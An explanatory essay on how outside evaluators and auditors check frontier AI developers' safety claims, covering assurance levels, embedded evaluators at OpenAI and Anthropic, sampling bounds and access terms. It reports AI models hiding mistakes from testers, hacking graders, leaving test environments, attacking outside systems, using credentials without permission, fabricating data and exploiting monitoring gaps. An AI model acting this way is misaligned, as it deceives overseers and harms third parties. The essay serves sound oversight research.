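# How independent oversight of frontier AI developers is verified, and what can block it

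## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and why their claims need checking

Independent oversight of frontier AI means that people outside an AI company check what the company claims about safety. A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most of the argument about oversight in 2026 concerned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both publish a system card (or model card) when they release a model, describing the model and the tests the company ran on it. Anthropic also issues risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. These long documents are full of safety claims, which are statements about a model, a safeguard or a company practice that could be true or false, but an outside reader can check few of them.

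On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six cases of its models misbehaving. In one case, which the company dated to 9 August, an unreleased research model inserted unrelated instructions into task summaries. OpenAI said it identified 27 affected summaries, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI published the number 27 and hold the company to it later. They cannot recount, because OpenAI holds the summaries, and they cannot rerun the model, because OpenAI had not released it. The number is also hard to interpret without the total number of summaries, since 27 in a hundred would mean the model was broken, while 27 in ten million would be a rare fault. If OpenAI supplied that total and described its search, readers would have to take those two claims on trust as well. OpenAI itself cautioned that the reports describe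 individual instances, do not measure how often misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) occurs, and leave out other known cases, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

Omissions are even harder to check than claims. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The Standard reported OpenAI's explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Outsiders could find the episode because the wiki is public, but the same behaviour inside OpenAI's own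 network would have left no public trace.

Some claims are about causes, and checking them takes more than counting incidents. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back. Testing such a claim would require the logs, the configuration files and ideally a second run with the configuration corrected.

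### Why more documents do not settle it

Publishing more is not enough, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in a September essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

Developers should also keep some safety-relevant information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept, because a complete account of how a safeguard against bioweapons fails also explains how to get round it. The second deserves more suspicion, because what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap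 with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, partly because many of the published details take an expert to interpret. It adds that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough information to tell whether the result holds elsewhere or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. For example, a lay reader who sees a low deception rate in a system card cannot tell whether the model seldom deceives or whether it recognised the test, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behaved well because of it.

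OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, drew much the same conclusion when the company released its six reports. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quoted him as saying that decisions about AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can ...".

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use these words loosely, which can benefit a company because "an outside group evaluated our model" sounds a lot like "an outside group confirmed what we said".

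An *evaluation* is usually a test in which researchers give an AI system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to find out what it can do (such as hack or help with dangerous biology) or to catch it behaving badly. Some evaluators assess a company's safety procedures instead of its models, as KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. *Verification* means establishing whether a particular claim is true. To verify the count of 27 summaries, an outsider would get the logs, search them using their own criteria and see whether they also find 27.

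Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI *auditing* as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. In the summaries case, an auditor would therefore check not only the count but also whether OpenAI's monitoring would have caught the behaviour if it had been less obvious, whether staff followed the company's policy once they knew, and whether that policy is good by industry standards.

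Since audits differ enormously in depth, the same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence their conclusions deserve. AAL-1, which the paper equates with the best of current practice, leaves the auditor relying heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organisation. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026, so no audit then on offer could exclude the possibility that a developer was deceiving its auditors about something important. (Several contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among them. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for more of it a little, though hardly their admission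 of what it cannot yet do.)

### Who does the checking

An overseer is any outside body that checks safety claims. Overseers differ mainly in what they can do when a company says no.

Private evaluators can do very little about it. They work by agreement with the developer, usually under contract. They offer expertise and, where the contract allows, can publish what they find. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what models can do and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Redwood Research studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. Transluce, another nonprofit, examines model behaviour and the methods for evaluating it. Commercial firms have joined them, including Vals AI and Faculty, which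 belongs to the consulting company Accenture.

Outside evaluators are small compared with the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom estimated in the KPBS story that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the same story that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

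Governments also run testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science and technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. Their staff test frontier models, often before release, and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyber threats that private evaluators lack. The institutes do not depend on developers for funding. But both governments set them up to work with companies by agreement, without the legal power to demand access to a model, so developers can refuse them too.

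Regulators and state prosecutors can use legal powers to obtain a developer's records. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described that summer's attack on the software platform Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judge can punish a company for ignoring a court order to hand over a log file, whereas refusing an evaluator's request for the same file leads at worst to criticism in a report. But regulators and prosecutors usually have fewer people who can interpret the file than evaluators do. In early autumn 2026 there was also no law requiring third-party evaluations, according to KPBS, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended that large developers engage outside evaluators.

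### How outside checking came to be promised

In 2020 a group led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI and later the lead author of the auditing paper, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how developers could make verifiable claims. Many organisations had adopted ethics principles by then, but outsiders found it hard to tell whether the AI systems reflected them. OpenAI wrote in its summary that this ambiguity could encourage developers to cut corners to compete. The report worked from questions that different people might ask. A user might ask whether a translation service protects confidential documents as its maker claims, and a regulator might ask what led to a self-driving car's accident. An academic might ask how to study large systems without industry's computing resources. The question that remains most relevant is whether a developer can verify that its competitors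 will follow best practice when cutting corners would give them an advantage.

The group listed ten mechanisms. The four institutional ones were third-party audits, red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), bounties for people who discover bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents. The three software mechanisms were audit trails, interpretability research and privacy-preserving machine learning. The three hardware mechanisms were secure chips, precise measurement of computing power and more computing power for academics. For auditing, the group recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund it. Six years later, Anthropic wrote that there was still "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", as quoted by Formosa Deportiva.

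In practice, developers adopted voluntary testing shortly before release. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of a model before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). They also had little time with it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told KPBS that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, independent evaluations often need 20 or more.

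More time would not have fixed the deeper problem with this arrangement. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release; that many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around a model as on the model itself; and that a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested undermines tests that look only at outputs. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it sells its services as an embedded evaluator, but events in the summer of 2026 strongly supported it.

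That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Apollo Research points out that the attack arose much earlier in development than final-checkpoint testing, so no amount of such testing could have caught it. METR investigated afterwards at OpenAI's invitation.

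The Decoder reported that in June, before the attack, Amodei had already written that the transparency laws Anthropic had backed were no longer enough. He called for mandatory third-party testing, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. On 9 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei published his essay three days later.

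### What Amodei and Altman promised

The essay proposes three steps for slowing AI development to a pace that safety work can match. The first is embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company, much like the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to that step unilaterally and asked governments to require other frontier developers to match it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commitment "a great idea" on social media and added "we will do the same", according to a Guardian report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*.

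| | Amodei, for Anthropic | Altman, for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | A team of embedded third-party evaluators, "such as METR" | "Independent evaluators" |
| How much | "Employee-like" in the essay, "employee-level" in his post; the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | "Employee-like" |
| How long | "Ongoing" in the essay, "permanent" in the post | Not stated |
| For what work | Checking that the company keeps its safety commitments and follows its own safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to judge alignment, both in finished models and in the training that produces them | Not stated |
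| Publication | Evaluators may publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control | Not stated |
| When | "Now" | "More to share soon" |

Amodei's terms leave some room for interpretation. Reuters, in The Indian Express, reports that the right to publish covers "key findings", whereas Nolan writes simply of findings, which could include much more. But the comparison with the access of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams gives an evaluator a definite standard: if those teams can open a system and the evaluator cannot, Anthropic has fallen short.

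Altman's pledge is much less detailed. "The same" could mean everything Amodei offered, including permanence and publication, or only employee-like access. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* interpreted the pledge as matching Amodei's first step but not endorsing his full plan. Within days, OpenAI clarified part of this by saying that assessors should have "editorial independence". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company then published seven principles for outside assessments, which include giving it time to fix any problems found before publication.

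Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside evaluation. Anthropic has since let evaluators in from October, and OpenAI from November. Many safety researchers think OpenAI's version falls far short of employee-like access, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

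## Turning a safety claim into questions that evidence can answer

A developer might claim that its models do not work against it. Even an evaluator with on-site access and permission to read the logs could not check that claim, because it is unclear which models it covers, whether lying to a user counts, and whether one bad session in ten million would make it false. The evaluator must therefore first specify the exact claim, the system and period it covers, the evidence that would refute it, and the confidence required.

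Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise all their work around trying to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Similarly, OpenAI writes in its guidance on third-party evaluations that the most useful reports specify which claim the evaluators set out to test. Its reason is that current models work inside a harness, the surrounding software that gives a model tools, keeps track of earlier steps and helps it recover from mistakes, and changing the harness can change how well the same model performs. A test result is therefore evidence about a model in a particular harness, and a claim about "the model" may be too broad.

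### Fixing the terms

Whether a model schemes depends on what "scheming" means, and people use the word for a range of things. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) therefore narrows the question to whether models ever attempt to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms.

OpenAI's September incident reports are a good test of that definition. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, a model that was answering questions about earnings in a California county used an exposed API key (a credential for a software service) without permission, still failed to find the figures, and made them up. Another model could not supply a web citation for its list of lakes, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. Neither model clearly tampered with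 the mechanisms that keep it aligned or under control. GPT-5.6 Sol is a more worrying case because its behaviour looks a lot like subversion. During its training, OpenAI found many instances in which the model added instructions for its future iterations on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. A model could pass an assessment for subversion while routinely fabricating data, so readers need to see the definition next to the result.

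A safety claim also needs to specify the system and the period it covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers whole companies over a set period. Participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's planned alignment assessment at OpenAI is much narrower, covering only the company's largest reinforcement learning run yet (training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score). Finding no problems in that run would be weak evidence about any other run.

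Apollo's scope at OpenAI is also narrow, and now disputed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo has access only to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet and its account is short, but if Meinke is right, the pilot cannot support a conclusion about OpenAI's models in general.

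The next step is to specify what evidence would refute the claim. "Our monitor catches at least 90% of sabotage attempts" can be refuted, unlike "We have strong safeguards", provided that the two sides agree beforehand how to stage the attempts and what result would count as failure, such as 150 catches out of 200 (75%). If they set the threshold afterwards, the developer can argue that 75% was good enough.

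Tests also rest on assumptions that can fail without anyone noticing. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identified three: the developer has thought of the threats that matter, the test tasks fairly represent the real danger, and the testers got the model to show what it can do. If the third assumption is false, for example, a reassuring score mostly reflects the testers' limits. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and they thought that many of them could not be justified well at the time.

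How much confidence to require in a safety claim depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. A company can tolerate some uncertainty about how often a model invents citations, but far less about whether it would sabotage its successor. For the graver kind of claim, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. The strength of that argument depends on how unlikely the catastrophe is and how sure the evaluator is. Evaluators should put all of this in writing, and *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template based on a survey of 28 earlier works. The template covers who the auditor is, what was evaluated, the methods, the resources and access available, the integrity of the process and who reviewed it, as well as justifications, limitations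 and assumptions.

### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

In November 2026 Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They are to assess four claims, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in OpenAI's wording: training did not incentivise subversion; strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it; models have not attempted it during internal use; and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

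These closely resemble a list Apollo published in October of claims any developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely, but some of the wording is softer. In October the tests had to suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion, whereas now they only have to fail to elicit any. The October list also said subversive reasoning "would be detected", which has become "detectable". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also uses the softer terms, which may be realistic about what six people can establish in four months. But they are easier to satisfy, because reasoning can be detectable even when nobody is running the monitor.

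**Training incentives.** In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If deceiving the grader or hiding from a monitor earns a higher score, training reinforces that behaviour, even though no one at the company wanted it. To look for this, evaluators read the graders and training tasks, search the records for episodes in which subversion raised the score, and compare checkpoints to see whether the model became more inclined to subversion. OpenAI has promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI provides some evidence for the concern. It found that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

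If Apollo finds no such episode, it may have missed a reward that works indirectly. For example, a grader that gives full marks whenever a task ends with no reported problems rewards a model for concealing problems, even if the grading criteria don't mention concealment. Later training can also undo a good result. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that in a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo, a model trained against deception became more deceptive again after further training for performance alone. Clean incentives in one part of training therefore may not carry over to the finished model.

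In tests and red teaming, evaluators create situations in which a model has a motive and an opportunity to subvert its developers, then observe what it does. One clear case of subversion refutes the claim, but repeated failures to find one support it only to the extent that the tests would have caught a model inclined to subvert. Redwood Research calls a statement about that extent a reliability claim, and points out that much depends on such claims. Anthropic used one to conclude that its Mythos Preview model probably has no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk, and was only "moderately confident" of it. METR's risk report also relies on reliability claims. Redwood argues that they are not strongly supported by current capability evaluations or by auditing games, in which one team looks for a flaw that another has planted in a model.

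The main reason for doubt is that models recognise tests. The study described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measured covert actions, such as lying, withholding information and deliberately underperforming, in 26 test setups. Training against scheming cut the rate from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The researchers also edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions rose when they removed a model's remarks that it was probably being tested, and fell when they added such remarks. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore be limited to tests.

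The problem persists in newer models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company now seeds test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more convincing, but admits that it measures evaluation awareness imperfectly.

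A clean result can also leave the absolute level of risk unknown if it is phrased as a comparison. In July 2026 Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports that it found no evidence of a substantially higher scheming risk than in the models it used for comparison. This helps someone decide whether Sol is worse than its predecessors, but if the predecessors schemed, Sol could scheme just as much and get the same result.

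**Internal use.** The third claim is about past behavior, and Apollo's October version of it included the word "never". Evaluators check it against logs of what models did inside the company, alerts from monitors and the company's incident records. A single confirmed attempt refutes the claim, so it matters a great deal what counts as "internal use". During the cybersecurity exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment, which is surely a control mechanism. If the exercise counts as internal use and July falls within the agreed period, this incident arguably makes the claim false before Apollo checks any logs.

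If the search finds nothing, attempts may still have gone unlogged, or been recorded in logs that no one read or that a reviewer misunderstood. Unlogged attempts are a realistic possibility. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system this summer, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

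The other three claims depend on **detectable reasoning**, because evaluators find much of their evidence by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace there, a clean search of training records or internal logs is much weaker evidence. Evaluators can test the claim by collecting known cases of covert behaviour and checking whether a monitor or a person could have spotted them from the reasoning alone. Cases that neither could spot would count against the claim. The 2025 study found some difficult cases, in which models acted covertly while correctly citing the rule against doing so, or used ordinary words in private, opaque senses.

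Known cases of test awareness were found partly because they were readable in what the model wrote, so even if every known case is readable, there may be others that are not. Apollo Research therefore wants external evaluators to have white-box access, which would let them look for test awareness that a model does not put into words. When Apollo Research wrote about such methods in 2024, no interpretability technique (a way of reading what a model computes internally) had proved robust enough for a safety case to rely on. Anthropic has since used white-box steering, which directly alters a model's internal activity, in its alignment tests of Mythos Preview.

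Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. If the reports appear in that order, readers of the first will largely have to assume detectability, and should treat any "nothing found" result in it as provisional until the second comes out.

### What finding nothing proves

An evaluator can quantify some of this uncertainty. Suppose OpenAI's staff and agents ran 10 million internal sessions (an invented figure) in the agreed period. The evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no violations. How many violations could there still be?

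Call the share of sessions that contain a violation *p*. The chance that one randomly chosen transcript is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 3,000 transcripts, the 95% upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that upper bound, 10 million sessions would include about 10,000 violations.

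If there had been more than 10,000 violations, the evaluator would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of drawing a clean sample. There may have been fewer, or none. The evaluator can't conclude from the sample alone that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that would require a starting assumption about how common violations were likely to be.

Reviewers also miss some violations. If they catch a share *s* of the violations they read, the chance that they find one in a given transcript falls to *s* × *p*, and the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*s* × *n*).

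| Share of violations that reviewers catch | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations this allows in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Half | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| One in ten | 1% | 100,000 |

Reading more transcripts lowers the bound slowly. Reviewers who catch every violation would need to read about 300,000 transcripts to lower it to 100 violations, and 95% of all 10 million to rule out even one at the same confidence. Reviewers who catch only half could not reach that confidence even by reading every transcript, because they would miss a lone violation half the time. Random sampling therefore cannot realistically establish that models never attempted subversion, so evaluators also need to search where attempts are most likely, such as sessions where a model had access to its own monitoring code. Targeted search is much better at finding violations, but it gives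 no such bound because the transcripts are no longer a random sample.

The calculation requires random selection, with every session equally likely to be chosen. It fails if the developer picks the transcripts. It also fails if some sessions never entered the pool, which is harder to notice. Agents that had used the exploit METR and Redwood found could have kept the relevant actions out of the monitoring records, and an evaluator could not learn about those actions from a sample of those records.

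The bound also depends on the transcripts being independent of one another. An evaluator who picks 30 projects at random and reads 100 transcripts from each has also read 3,000. But if the transcripts within a project are much alike, because the same agents did the same sort of work, the sample is worth closer to 30 independent transcripts, and the bound rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%. Reviewers' mistakes can also be correlated. The formula treats every violation as equally easy to notice, so if one method of concealment fools every reviewer, the bound does not apply to violations hidden that way.

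Evaluators can estimate *s* by planting violations among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewers find. But people who write fake violations tend to write ones they would recognise, so the true catch rate for a capable model's best attempt is probably lower than the estimate. Redwood makes the same objection to reliability claims.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Even with a perfect sample, the evaluator must trust whoever supplied the logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits largely by how much such trust they still require.

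The 3,000 transcripts can illustrate the difference, although the example is not from the paper. In an audit at AAL-1, the company might draw the sample and hand it over. The 0.1% bound would hold if the company drew the sample honestly, and the auditor could draw conclusions mainly about the system that produced those sessions. At AAL-2, the auditor would rely less on the company's word, perhaps by drawing the sample directly from the logs, and would also ask which teams use models in ways that leave no logs and what managers do when an alert arrives. AAL-3 would remove more of the remaining assumptions. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deleted incriminating sessions beforehand or deceived the auditor in some other way that mattered. Every conclusion below that level assumes that the company has not seriously deceived the auditor.

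Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should get more access as an audit's scope and intended level of assurance increase. They list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff as forms of access. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole after examining only one component.

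The paper points out that even a deep audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its model or the software around it. It proposes that each finding come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving things, such as safety culture, in depth, carry out fresh reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

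They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI generally, which they define to include models up to a year behind the best. The best audits already reach AAL-1, so it requires no new methods. It would still be a real advance for most companies, because most outside assessments in January 2026 relied on public information and publicly available products. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. That seems right, given how many of the year's incidents happened inside companies and well before release, which an audit of a finished product would not cover.

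AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet achievable, for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the records are genuine and complete, and the techniques for establishing that were not ready. Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the missing research, and ask the leading companies to pilot AAL-3 audits early and AAL-4 audits later.

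A single scale may not be enough, because depth and breadth do not always rise together. Apollo has been promised deep access at OpenAI, including training data and intermediate checkpoints, but the scope Meinke describes is very narrow. METR's risk report covers several companies but depends on what each chose to provide. It is hard to see which of the two should rank higher. The paper proposing the scale acknowledges that choosing the right level for a given purpose is complex, and it accepts that individual audits may concentrate on particular areas as long as auditors collectively cover everything. It also calls for every audit report to state its scope, conclusions and reasoning alongside its level. This would address the problem for people who read the report, but it would do little for those who only see "AAL-2" in a press release.

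Those readers could easily mistake the level for a safety grade. An audit at AAL-2 might conclude, with good evidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible, and its findings could be worse than those of an audit at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could decay into a "checkbox exercise", and they propose a body to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from poor ones. That would discourage sloppy audits, but it would not stop a company from advertising its level and leaving out the findings.

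A fuller profile in the style of *Audit Cards*, with separate entries for scope, access and assumptions, would be harder to misuse in this way, but also harder to write into a contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and a procurement officer can demand AAL-2 in one line. It is probably most practical for buyers and regulators to use both, demanding a minimum level and reading the profile before they rely on a result.

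## Agreeing what evaluators may see and publish

How much private evaluators can check depends on what the developer agrees to show them. Separate publication terms, which can be much more restrictive, limit what the public learns. In the summer of 2026, two outside researchers spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal systems and wrote a 61-page report. OpenAI received the full report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA.

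### Models, reasoning and training data

Evaluators can be given different degrees of access to a model. With *black-box* access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. *White-box* access adds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity. *Grey-box* access falls in between and might include the probabilities the model assigned to words it did not output.

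Black-box access may be enough to check a minor update to a familiar model. It is much less effective for detecting scheming, since models can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Developers fear that deeper access could lead to theft, since anyone who copies the weights can try to strip out the model's safeguards.

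OpenAI's November agreements divide this access oddly. On the terms announced so far, Apollo and METR, which report mainly to the public, seem to work from what the models write and do, while Goodfire, an interpretability company that will analyse the models' internals, reports mainly to OpenAI. Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and METR can sample checkpoints from one training run. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

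Without intermediate checkpoints, an evaluator may find that a finished model deceives users but can't tell when in training the behavior appeared or which change caused it. OpenAI writes that it has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. A developer has reason to be more careful about sharing a full series of checkpoints, because it would show which changes to training worked, which rivals would want to know.

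The chain of thought often reveals why a model did something. An agent that deletes a log file might be tidying up or hiding evidence, and the deletion alone doesn't show which. Developers commonly show customers only a summary of it, because a rival could train its own model on the full text. They have been more open with evaluators. Every company in METR's spring risk assessment gave METR the raw chains of thought of its most capable internal models, and OpenAI has promised Apollo the available reasoning from reinforcement learning runs, along with the rewards.

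Evaluators who are allowed to read a model's reasoning still need permission to publish it. METR removed some longer extracts of reasoning from its 2025 report on GPT-5, as METR staff member Sato explained in a comment on the forum LessWrong. It also removed details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions, but readers cannot check that and must rely on METR for it.

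Training data can show whether a model scored well on a test because it behaves well or because it was trained for the test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, argued that outsiders need access to such data to establish, for example, whether a developer trained its model to do well on a test of whether models resist being shut down. Developers guard the data because it accounts for much of the difference in quality between models, and because some of it may invite lawsuits. If OpenAI alone decides which training data are "relevant" to Apollo's work, Apollo is unlikely to find a bad incentive in a dataset that nobody at OpenAI had thought to worry about.

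### Code, documents and staff

A company can describe what its monitor should catch, but an evaluator with access to the code can also see which actions never reach the monitor. METR and Redwood had access to internal code and documentation when they found the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring described earlier. The same code would be useful to an attacker and might be useful to a misaligned model, which is a good reason to keep the details out of a public report but a weaker reason to withhold them from the evaluator.

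When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are probably the hardest of these to slant, because employees wrote them for colleagues, whereas a company can polish a written answer before sending it. But internal documents contain trade secrets and frank remarks that could embarrass the company in court or in the press. Workplace chat contains even more of both, and OpenAI's evaluators will not see the company's workplace chat. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio.

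Von Arx also said that employees "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators can request only the logs they know about, but an engineer can tell them about others. Developers worry that an employee will reveal a secret or say something wrong that is then published as fact.

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI, by contrast, selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can propose names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks management has hidden a problem therefore can't discuss it with Apollo without management finding out.

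Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week in August. Apollo can check the monitor's logs for a gap and publish the finding if there is one. If the logs are inconclusive, Apollo can ask OpenAI for a company attestation, a formal statement that the engineer's account is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report the outage.

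This rule is defensible because the engineer may have misremembered, and an attestation puts the company on record, which would look very bad if the statement later proved false. But the rule works worst for facts that left no written record, which are the facts for which interviews matter most. Requesting an attestation also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked. If Apollo has interviewed only a few approved people, OpenAI may be able to guess who.

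### Devices, premises and time

In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood's researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises". METR's six staff at Anthropic also have company hardware and office space. Without these, an evaluator has to rely on files the company exports and can't easily follow a lead from one system into another. Developers insist on company hardware because it makes it harder for evaluators to copy secrets. It may also let the developer see which files an evaluator opens, and so infer what the evaluator suspects.

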